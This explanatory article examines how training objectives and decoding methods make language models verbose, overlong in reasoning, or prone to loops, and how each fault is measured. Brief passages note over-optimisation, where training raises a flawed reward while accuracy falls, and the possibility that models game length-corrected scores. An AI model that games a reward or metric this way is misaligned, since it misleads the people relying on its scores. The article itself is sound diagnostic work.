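# How training objectives make language models write too much and repeat themselves

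## How language models are trained and how an answer ends

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything written so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do programs that write code or work through mathematics. The models often write more than the task needs. The extra text takes computing time, adds to the bill where a provider charges by the amount of text, and makes the part the reader wanted harder to find. Users tend to use the word "verbosity" for three separate faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

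A *verbose answer* is a finished answer that is longer than its content needs. For example, a model asked at what temperature water boils at sea level might reply that it boils at 100 °C, then add paragraphs on air pressure, cooking in the mountains, Anders Celsius and the effect of salt, and a final paragraph that repeats the answer. This answer is verbose even if every sentence is true, because the first sentence already answered the question.

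Reasoning models write out their working, called the *reasoning trace*, before they answer. *Overlong reasoning* is a trace longer than the model needs to reach the same accuracy. For example, a model asked to add 17 and 26 might reach 43 in its first line, then recheck it by adding the numbers in the other order, splitting them into tens and units, and counting up from 26, and finally answer 43 four hundred words later. On a hard problem, the model may need a long trace to get the answer right, so length alone doesn't make a trace overlong.

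In a *loop*, a model repeats the same passage, or nearly the same one, many times in one output. A model summarising a lease might write that the tenant must give two months' notice, then repeat this until the token limit cuts the text off in the middle of a word. Real loops can develop more gradually. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small open reasoning model working on a contest problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words. The model counted the pairings correctly, then derived one simple fact over and over in varying words, and finally repeated a single statement without ever moving on.

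Length and repetition need separate scores, because a long essay scores high on length but low on repetition. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure over-generation by counting tokens, and repetition by the share of short word sequences in a response that are distinct. They note that both behaviours are rare under ordinary prompts, so an average over a test set can hide them.

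### How an answer ends

The unit in which a model reads and writes is the *token*, a word or part of one. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands. A separate rule, the *decoding* method, picks one of them, the software appends it to the text, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one factor per token:

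p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the main ways to pick the next token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most probable tokens more strongly and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. At temperature zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Greedy decoding never revises a token, so it can miss a text that is more probable as a whole.

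This procedure does not fix the answer's length in advance. The vocabulary includes a special *stop token*, also called the end-of-sequence token, and the answer ends when decoding picks it. The stop token competes with all the other tokens on the same terms at every step, and *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) uses this point to argue against reading any intention into the end of a reply. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if decoding never picks the stop token, the model writes until it has used up its context window, the most text it can handle at once. Whoever runs the model can also set a lower cap. In chat models, the stop token is often the marker that closes the assistant's turn. Reasoning models commonly have another marker that closes the trace, and decoding has to pick it before the answer can start.

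Small changes in the stop token's probability can greatly change the length of an answer. If that probability were the same at every step, say *s*, the average output would be 1/*s* tokens long, which is 200 tokens at 0.5% and 400 at 0.25%. In real models, the stop token is very unlikely in mid-sentence and much more likely after a full stop, so the length depends on its probability at the few places where the answer could reasonably end. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), an audit of services that pad their output and charge for it, tracked the average stop-token probability over each response and found that padding attacks lowered it sharply.

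The three faults look different at the level of individual tokens. In a verbose answer, the model passes several good stopping places before it generates the stop token. In overlong reasoning, it passes chances to close the trace. In a loop, it keeps choosing tokens that continue the cycle, and greedy decoding has no randomness that could lead it out. Raising the temperature adds randomness. When Pipis and colleagues did this with open reasoning models, looping largely disappeared, but small models that had learned from a larger model's traces still wrote much longer responses than the larger model did.

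### The training stages

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to raise or lower a quantity called the *objective*. A modern model goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and each stage starts from the previous stage's saved weights, called a *checkpoint*.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Its objective, *likelihood training*, is to make the actual next token of existing text as probable as possible, over a vast collection of web pages, books and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which published the data and checkpoints from every stage of its open models, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage, followed by 100 billion tokens of more selective material and then a set of long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and isn't specifically trained to finish a reply. Lambert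 gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a later presidential candidate, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained relative, replied in two sentences and stopped.

*Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same next-token objective to a narrower set of text, example prompts with good answers. It teaches the model to reply to a prompt, where a base model would just continue the text. Because the example answers end, it also affects where the stop token becomes probable. People write some of the examples, but other models now write most of them. Training a student model on a teacher model's text is called *distillation*.

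Preference training works on whole answers. Its raw material is the *preference pair*: two answers to one prompt, of which a person or a model has marked one as better. The older route first trains a *reward model* to give each answer a score R, such that the difference between two scores predicts which answer wins:

p(answer A beats answer B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the checkpoint it started from. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of answers, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Lambert prints one Tülu 3 model's answers to the same question before and after DPO. They have similar content, but the later answer is considerably longer and adds numbered lists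 and bold headings, even though the model's developers used a length-controlled form of DPO.

The last stage is usually reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. The check might test whether the final number is right or whether the code passes its tests. The model under training, now called the *policy*, writes several responses to a prompt, called *rollouts*, and the check scores them. Training then makes rollouts that scored better than expected more probable and the rest less probable. A rollout's *advantage* is the difference between its score and the expected score, which *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method, estimates from the other rollouts for the same prompt. A plain correctness check gives a right answer the same reward whether it takes two hundred tokens or twenty thousand. In *What Broke & Why*,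 a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement.

Developers reorder these stages freely. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1, the open reasoning model of early 2025, was trained first on a small set of reasoning examples, then with long reinforcement learning, then with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, many of them filtered from its own reinforcement-learning output, and finally with more reinforcement learning. In several 2026 recipes, developers train specialist models and then distil them into one. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. These differences make it harder to find the cause of a habit, because a model trained on another model's output can pick up a habit that came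 from reinforcement learning without going through reinforcement learning itself.

### What it means for training to cause a fault

A training objective causes a behaviour if changing the objective, or the data it is applied to, changes the behaviour while the architecture, prompts and decoding stay the same. Finding that a model trained in a certain way writes too much is not enough to show that the training caused it.

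The Olmo 3 models partly provide such a test. Ettinger and colleagues trained two versions from one base model: Think, which writes long traces, and Instruct, which answers briefly without them. Both have the same network design, so the difference must come from later training. But the versions differ in their fine-tuning examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. Instruct started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, when the model had already learned to write long traces. A further round of fine-tuning on examples without traces was enough to make its answers succinct and remove the traces entirely, before preference training began.

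Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner experiment in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained one fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, a small open model, on a set of open-ended questions, using the same reinforcement learning procedure with two different rewards. One was a reward model trained on human preference pairs and meant to capture helpfulness. The other was a formula that depended only on output length and was highest at exactly 156 tokens. Outputs averaged 100 tokens before this training and 118 after training on the formula. Somewhat surprisingly, they averaged 230 after training on the reward model. Since only the reward differed between the two runs, it is a cause of the gap.

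A fault can have more than one cause in this sense. If a model loops at temperature zero but not at 0.8, decoding is a cause. If better training data also stops the loop at temperature zero, training is a cause too, and the choice between the two remedies depends on what else each would change. Lambert warns that the random seed of a training run can have meaningful effects on the final model, so a difference in length between two runs means little unless it exceeds the difference between repeats of the same run. The choice of which checkpoint to release can also affect length. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that scores on some mathematics tests rise with response length, so when checkpoints tied on average score, they gave those tests less weight to avoid picking a model just because it wrote more.

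OpenAI (2022) suspected the training data before these experiments were run. Its announcement of ChatGPT that November listed among the model's limitations that it was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases. OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". These trainers had written example conversations for fine-tuning and ranked alternative replies for the reward model. The second was over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising an imperfect score while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Verma describes one of his own runs in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy went down.

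OpenAI offered no measurements with the statement, and its two reasons call for different fixes. Better preference pairs would address the trainers' bias, but over-optimisation could persist, since any learned score has flaws that training can exploit. Preferring longer answers isn't always a mistake. Lambert points out that many users prefer them too, and that a fuller reply can be more useful. The data problem remained three years after the ChatGPT launch, when Ettinger and colleagues wrote that the preferred answers in preference data are often significantly longer than the rejected ones, a *length bias*. For their chat data, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.

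Someone whose model writes too much can start by measuring which of the three faults it has and how badly. They can then test the decoding settings, since trying a new temperature takes only minutes, and next examine the architecture. After that, they can work through the training stages in order, from next-token training through preference data, reward models and DPO to reinforcement learning, checking at each stage whether changing the objective or the data changes the fault. Once they find the cause, they can correct it there and repeat the original measurements to see whether the correction worked.

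## Measuring excess length and repetition

Average tokens per output is a poor guide to all three faults. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts at an average of 300 tokens. If ten of those outputs now loop until they reach a 32,000-token limit, the average rises to about 617, although the other 990 haven't changed. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model had become twice as wordy and start rewriting its preference data. The median would stay near 300 and hide the loops.

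Four other measurements separate the faults better. Length on prompts that need only a short answer shows whether answers are verbose. Measuring length separately for right and wrong answers helps to identify overlong reasoning. The share of outputs that hit the token limit shows how often the model keeps generating until it is cut off, and the loop rate shows how often these outputs are loops.

### Verbose answers

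Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a test, YapBench, from 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. Where reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum, they rewrote or dropped the prompt. A model's YapScore on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that minimum:

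YapScore = max(0, length of reply − length of minimal sufficient answer)

The minimal answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". A reply that gives the temperature on two scales and adds a note about impurities and pressure is 147 characters long and scores 146. Characters are a fairer unit than tokens because models differ in how they split text into tokens.

The prompts fall into three categories: 126 short factual questions, 118 requests for a single command or line of code, and 60 inputs too vague to answer, such as "help" or a row of dots. For a vague input, the minimum answer is a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification. When sent only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and Jackie Robinson's shirt number. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median scores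 in the three categories.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, all from 2025 or earlier, without a system prompt and at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. A few of the results, in median excess characters:

| Model | Vague inputs | Facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
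| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 273 | 40 | 666.5 | 326.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest YapIndex. Newer models were only slightly wordier overall. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Borisov and colleagues also conclude that verbosity doesn't rise steadily with capability. They didn't plot a capability score, so they base this conclusion on comparisons between individual models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97, while the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 285 and 333. Borisov and colleagues suspect that post-training determines how verbose a model is, though a leaderboard can't establish this.

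A model's excess length often varies by category of prompt. GPT-5's answers were almost minimal for factual questions but wordy for vague prompts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash added most of its excess around code. Anyone diagnosing a model should therefore write minimal answers to the kinds of prompts its users send.

YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct, so a short wrong answer scores as well as a short right one. It also leaves out the reasoning trace when the provider reports it separately. When sent only "1", Olmo 3.1 32B Think wrote several hundred words of reasoning about what the user might want, then replied "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" Only the reply would count towards its YapScore. Turning reasoning on had no consistent effect on the excess length of visible answers. It raised the YapIndex of Qwen-Plus from 267 to 800, halved that of DeepSeek V3.2 and barely changed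 that of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Length-controlled win rates

Many prompts have no minimal sufficient answer. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could reasonably answer. For open-ended prompts, evaluators usually ask a judge, often another language model, to compare each answer with one from a reference model. The share of comparisons that a model wins is its *win rate*. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate just by writing more.

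AlpacaEval 2, a test with 805 general prompts, corrects for this with a regression, a statistical fit that estimates how much each factor contributes to the judge's choices. In simplified form:

p(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + b × d)))

Here *d* is how much longer the model's answer is than the reference answer, *b* is how strongly length sways the judge, and *q* is the preference that remains when the lengths are equal. The evaluator fits *q* and *b* to the judge's choices, then recalculates the win rate without the length term. If *q* is 0.2 and *b* × *d* is 0.4, the raw win rate is about 65% and the length-controlled one about 55%. Dubois and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and, according to Borisov and colleagues, found that it brought the results closer to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers.

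But the regression can't distinguish padding from substance. Borisov and colleagues also cite Hu and colleagues (2024), who argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, removing the length term takes away some credit that the longer answer deserved. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also suggests that models might still game the corrected score.

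A length-controlled win rate doesn't measure excess length, which is its main drawback for diagnosis. A model could write three times as much as the reference model and still have a length-controlled win rate of 50%. The metric is useful for checking that a more concise version of a model hasn't become worse, provided the evaluator also reports the lengths.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating a word limit in the prompt and counting violations, which removes doubt about what length the user wanted. For each prompt, the limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models of the time, and any answer that exceeded it automatically lost the comparison. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of the AlpacaEval prompts, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct broke it on 7.0%. The test only measures whether a model follows a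 stated limit, and a model that does so may still ramble when the prompt doesn't give one.

### Overlong reasoning

Wrong answers often come with longer traces, partly because hard problems require more work. A change in accuracy can therefore change the average length even if right and wrong answers each stay the same length. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens when it is right and 10,000 when it is wrong. It averages 3,600 tokens at 80% accuracy and 5,200 at 60%. Measuring right and wrong answers separately shows that the increase came from lower accuracy. Loops should be counted separately first, since a trace that loops until the token limit never reaches an answer and inflates the average length of wrong answers.

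Long traces on correct answers are a better sign of overlong reasoning, but the direct test is to run the same model on the same problems with less reasoning and see whether accuracy falls.

Published comparisons between models only approximate this test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points on its Intelligence Index at their highest effort settings. GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. This shows that a model can reach that score with about a third of the tokens Fable 5.1 used, but not that Fable 5.1 itself could.

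In October Artificial Analysis released a fifth version of its index, which is divided equally between knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model used 275 million output tokens on the whole index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, and calls it "very verbose". GPT-6 Astra used 54.3 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Fable 5.2 used about five times as many tokens as Astra but also scored higher, with 65 points to Astra's 57.

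These totals come from hard tasks, including scientific research in a terminal and code changes that a project's maintainer would accept, so they provide little evidence of how wordy a model is when someone asks it a simple question. They also don't show that the tokens were wasted. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was the only model from outside OpenAI on the frontier of score against output tokens, meaning that no other model matched its score with fewer tokens. The same article notes that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code because it more often left out key facts, a fault that a count of excess tokens would not detect.

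The tokens-per-task figure is also an average. Artificial Analysis divides a model's total output by the number of tasks, so a few very long outputs could raise the figure considerably.

### Cut-off outputs and loops

An output that hits the token limit may have looped, or it may be a long answer that was cut off. Most software that runs models records why each output ended, so cut-off outputs are easy to count, but telling the two cases apart takes a further check.

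Van Strien (2026), in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop*, found both loops and cut-off text in the output of models that transcribe scanned pages. On a set of historical newspapers with a limit of 16,384 tokens, 190 pages hit the limit. Fewer than half were loops, and the rest were dense pages with more text than the limit allowed. A cut-off page needs a higher limit, but raising it would only let a looping model repeat itself for longer.

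Van Strien's test for loops uses ordinary file compression, which shortens text by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier copies. It takes any output of at least 3,000 characters, compresses the last 500, and flags the output if those 500 shrink to less than 30% of their original size. One model, given a blank page from an 1881 entomology journal, wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times, and the end of its output shrank to 11.6%. The test compresses only the end because a model may transcribe most of a page correctly before it starts to loop.

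The check caught 736 of 749 looped pages in its first collection and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. Van Strien had chosen the thresholds using those same pages, which inflates the result, but the check also did well on a second collection, catching 392 of 412 loops with 75 false alarms. Tables with empty cells and index pages with rows of dots caused false alarms. The check missed loops that count upwards, because the numbers change on each pass.

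Checking only the last 500 characters would also miss two kinds of repetition in reasoning traces. If a model loops for a while and then recovers, the end of its output looks normal. If the repeated passage is longer than 500 characters, the last 500 don't contain a full copy of it. Compressing longer stretches throughout the trace would address both problems, but it would require a new threshold, because longer text compresses better even without loops.

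Other detectors count repeats directly. Pipis and colleagues mark a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026 by Liquid AI, a developer of small models, uses a much looser rule, which requires a section to repeat at least four times, over at least 60 characters.

The difference matters for short loops. Suppose a model writes a 12-token sentence ten times in a row. The 30-token sequence that starts at token 1 appears again at token 13, token 25 and so on, and the last one that fits within the 120 tokens starts at token 85. That makes eight appearances, too few for the rule of Pipis and colleagues, which would detect the loop only once the model had written the sentence 22 times. Liquid AI's rule easily detects the original loop, which has ten repeats over roughly 500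 characters.

The two rules suit different purposes. Solutions to competition mathematics problems are often long and restate formulas for good reasons, and a strict rule avoids counting those restatements as loops. Liquid AI wanted to find the token where each loop began so that it could retrain the model at that point, and a strict rule would have discarded many usable examples. However, the looser rule may wrongly flag a table or a program with several identical lines.

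Loop rates therefore mean little without the rule used to detect loops. Liquid AI found loops in 10.2% of outputs from an early checkpoint of its LFM2.5-2.6B model, and Pipis and colleagues found them in 30% of outputs from OpenThinker3-1.5B under greedy decoding. These figures don't show which model loops more, because the detectors, prompts and decoding settings all differed.

All of these detectors compare wording, so they miss a model that restates one idea in new words. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. It made a mistake in the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, then started again and repeated the mistake several times. If the wording varies enough between attempts, no 30-token sequence repeats and the text compresses about as well as ordinary prose. Liquid AI cites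 a finding by Duan and colleagues (2026) that models get stuck on an idea before they start repeating the same words, so these detectors may detect a loop only in its later stage.

Detecting repeated ideas requires some judgement of meaning. Borisov and colleagues describe an automatic method called ConCISE, by Ghafari and colleagues (2025). It produces shortened versions of an answer and uses a language model to check that they keep the meaning. If much of the text can be cut, the answer was redundant. The method needs several extra model calls per answer, and its results depend on which model does the shortening. For a first diagnosis, it is easier to read a couple of dozen of the longest outputs that no detector flagged.

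## Testing whether the decoding method is the cause

The decoding method is the first possible cause to check, because there is strong, long-standing evidence that it can make a model repeat itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million weights, continue the opening words of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 texts with each decoding method and counted a text as repetitive if it ended with some phrase occurring at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of texts were repetitive. When they used the same weights but drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, 0.22% were, slightly below the 0.28% they found in human writing.

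### Why the most probable text repeats

Likelihood training aims to match the probabilities of real text, but the most probable text under a good model doesn't necessarily read best, because it can be very unlike typical text. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has only about 60.

Holtzman and colleagues measured the same gap in text with *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 under GPT-2 Large, and greedy text had 1.50. Human text ranks far below the text the model finds most probable, so a better search would move further from human writing rather than find excellent, more probable text that greedy decoding missed. The researchers conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, which leads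 them to use less predictable words.

Repetition also feeds itself. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones, each repetition made the next one more probable.

Unrestricted sampling has the opposite fault. Its texts had a perplexity of 22.73 and drifted into nonsense, including a bird called "umidauda". The model gives a tiny probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and sampling picks one of them often enough to derail a text. Holtzman and colleagues proposed *nucleus sampling*, which discards this low-probability tail and samples from the rest. It brought perplexity to 13.13 and repetition to 0.36%, both close to the human figures. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why this works. Discarding every token below a suitable probability threshold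 can guarantee that each remaining token has some chance of occurring in real text.

### What each method does to the same probabilities

Suppose a model summarising a lease has just written "The tenant must give two months' notice." The table shows five invented candidates for the next token. "The" would start the same sentence again, "Rent" and "Pets" would start new ones, and "Purple" makes no sense here. All figures except the raw scores are percentages.

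| Next token | Raw score | Probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus, 90% | Penalty, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3.00 | 40.0 | 58.2 | 29.8 | 42.1 | 28.8 |
| Rent | 2.53 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 23.6 | 26.3 | 29.7 |
| Stop token | 2.31 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| Pets | 1.61 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 14.9 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| Purple | 0.92 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 10.5 | 0 | 5.9 |

Greedy decoding picks "The" every time, although the model gives the other options combined a 60% chance. If the same probabilities recur after the copied sentence, greedy decoding picks "The" again, and the output loops. Sampling at temperature 1 would start the copy 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises that to 58%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 30% but doubles the chance of "Purple".

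Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. Here the top three tokens total only 85%, so a 90% nucleus also includes "Pets" but drops "Purple". If the software applies a temperature of 2 before this step rather than after it, the top four tokens total only 89.5%, so the nucleus keeps "Purple" too.

*Beam search* keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. With a width of two, it keeps "The" at 40% and "Rent" at 25%. Each further word of a copied sentence is easy to predict, say 95%, so "The tenant" has a probability of 38%. A new sentence could continue in many ways, so its probability falls faster. If the best continuation of "Rent" has a probability of 40%, that text falls to 10%. With a width of three, beam search also keeps the text that has already ended, which stays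 at 20%. After "The" and 14 more copied words, the copy is less probable than the ended text. GPT-2 behaved much like this. Beam search with a width of 16 produced repetitive endings in 28.94% of texts, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute most of the drop in repetition at larger widths to shorter output. From a width of 64, the model tended to stop immediately.

A *repetition penalty* lowers the scores of tokens that the text already contains. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *CTRL* so that a model could answer factual questions greedily without repeating itself. Sampling risks a wrong answer, such as Melbourne for the capital of Australia. They divided the score of each token already in the text by about 1.2. In the lease example, this lowers "The" from 3.00 to 2.50, just enough for greedy decoding to choose "Rent". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives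 a common later version that multiplies negative scores by the penalty instead, since dividing them would make the token more likely. It also describes simpler penalties that subtract a fixed amount once if a token has already appeared, or an amount for each time it has appeared.

These penalties also apply to repetition that the text needs, such as an ordinary "The" or a line break. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes an alternative called DRY, which penalises a token only if it would continue a copy of earlier text. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copied stretch. Keskar and colleagues noted that their own penalty works only if the model has learned sufficiently reliable probabilities. It can change which token is chosen, but the model must still give a good alternative a high enough probability.

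### Changing the decoding, then the weights

The test first runs one model on the same prompts with greedy decoding and with the developer's recommended settings, using several samples per prompt, the same token limit and no penalties. For reasoning models, the recommended temperature is usually between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). The test then runs another model on those prompts with the same decoding settings. An earlier checkpoint or the teacher model makes a more informative comparison than an unrelated model.

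| Same weights, new decoding | Same decoding, new weights | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Loops vanish | Loops remain | The decoding method, which makes both models loop |
| Loops remain | Loops vanish | The weights, and so training or architecture |
| Loops vanish | Loops vanish | Both: the decoding exposes a weakness that the other model lacks |
| Loops remain | Loops remain | The prompts, the software, or a weakness that the models share |

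In practice, loop rates fall without reaching zero, so the size of each drop matters more than whether decoding is labelled the cause. If nothing helps, the software may not be recognising the model's stop token, which is worth ruling out before looking for a deeper cause.

Recent models still respond strongly to the first half of the test. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), one model had a repetition rate of 26.6% under greedy decoding and 5.9% under sampling. Replacing two tokens where the repetition began cut these rates to 10.8% and 0.7%, so many loops depended on those two tokens. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), Roush, Nguyen and colleagues found that 50–61% of greedy reasoning traces on two sets of mathematics problems ended in a loop. With a sampling rule that keeps only tokens whose raw scores are close to the highest, the same models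 looped in 3–21% of traces and scored 9 to 16 percentage points higher. Anyone who uses greedy decoding to make evaluations of reasoning models reproducible may therefore be measuring a fault that users rarely see.

The software needs to stay the same too. Roush and colleagues point out that three widely used programs for running models apply temperature before they discard unlikely tokens, while another, llama.cpp, applies it afterward by default. As "Purple" showed, the same settings can then allow different tokens.

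### The temperature sweep on reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues ran both halves of the test on nine open reasoning models, using the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They generated 20 responses per problem from each model at each of six temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, or 1,200 responses per model at each temperature. They capped responses at 30,000 tokens, used no repetition penalty, and applied the strict loop rule described earlier.

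All nine models looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. At temperature zero the rates were as follows:

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

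The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of weights. QwQ-32B is the teacher whose text trained the two OpenThinker3 models. Under the same greedy rule, the smaller student looped more than seven times as often as the teacher. The gap remained when Pipis and colleagues required 60 repeats instead of 20 to count a loop, with rates of 27% for the student and 3% for the teacher. They found the same ordering on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

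So greedy decoding does not force a model to loop. It left 96% of one model's responses free of loops, so it cannot be the whole reason another model looped in 30%. Even the teacher sometimes loops, though, and Hugging Face's *QwQ-32B* page advises using a temperature of 0.6 instead of greedy decoding to avoid endless repetitions. Holtzman and colleagues had doubted that larger models or better architectures would solve the problem as long as training used the standard next-token objective. QwQ-32B doesn't settle that, because its developers also used reinforcement learning and the two studies used very different prompts.

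Looping also varied with problem difficulty. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared looping at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third. The Phi-4 models looped more often on easy problems. They often got stuck after presenting the answer, repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they reached the answer more often when the problem was easy.

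Higher temperatures removed most loops, but both students still wrote substantially longer responses than their teacher. If decoding had been the only problem, the higher temperatures should also have closed most of this gap in length.

A smaller experiment shows the two halves of the test side by side. Pipis and colleagues took OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping attempt at the letter-pairing problem and cut it off where the final loop began. Both models then continued from exactly the same text. Under greedy decoding the student looped in all five attempts. The teacher escaped in all five, although some of its continuations miscounted a case. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check whether each contained an insight that would help to solve the problem:

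| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B (student) | 1 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| QwQ-32B (teacher) | 34 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

Raising the student's temperature increased the count from 1 to 8, while switching to the teacher's weights at the lower temperature increased it from 1 to 34. These counts come from one problem, chosen because the student had failed on it, but they separate the effects of temperature and weights more directly than the averages do.

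The result on the digit problem was less clear. When the teacher took over late, after the student had repeated the same mistake several times, it looped in all five greedy attempts too. With sampling at temperature 0.7, the teacher still did better, making progress in 34 of 50 continuations against the student's 10. Evidently, a model can get stuck when continuing a confused text that it would not have written itself.

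### What the comparison leaves open

Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping, and they support this with a theoretical argument and experiments on small models trained from scratch. The teacher–student gap alone supports only the weaker claim that the two models differ because of what they learned or what they can represent. OpenThinker3-1.5B may have learned the traces badly, or it may be too small to learn them well, since it has about a twentieth of its teacher's weights. The pattern may not be universal, since *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation.

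The student's and teacher's lengths at higher temperatures may also not be strictly comparable. Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default limits on unlikely tokens, so the decoding may have differed slightly between the two. Those limits have no effect at temperature zero, so the comparison of 30% with 4% is cleaner.

### How far temperature can help

Temperature works by giving the model chances to leave a loop. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, studied this in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of small open models, and found that escape depends on the gap between the raw score of the repeated token and that of its best competitor:

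odds of the competitor against the repeated token = exp(−gap / temperature)

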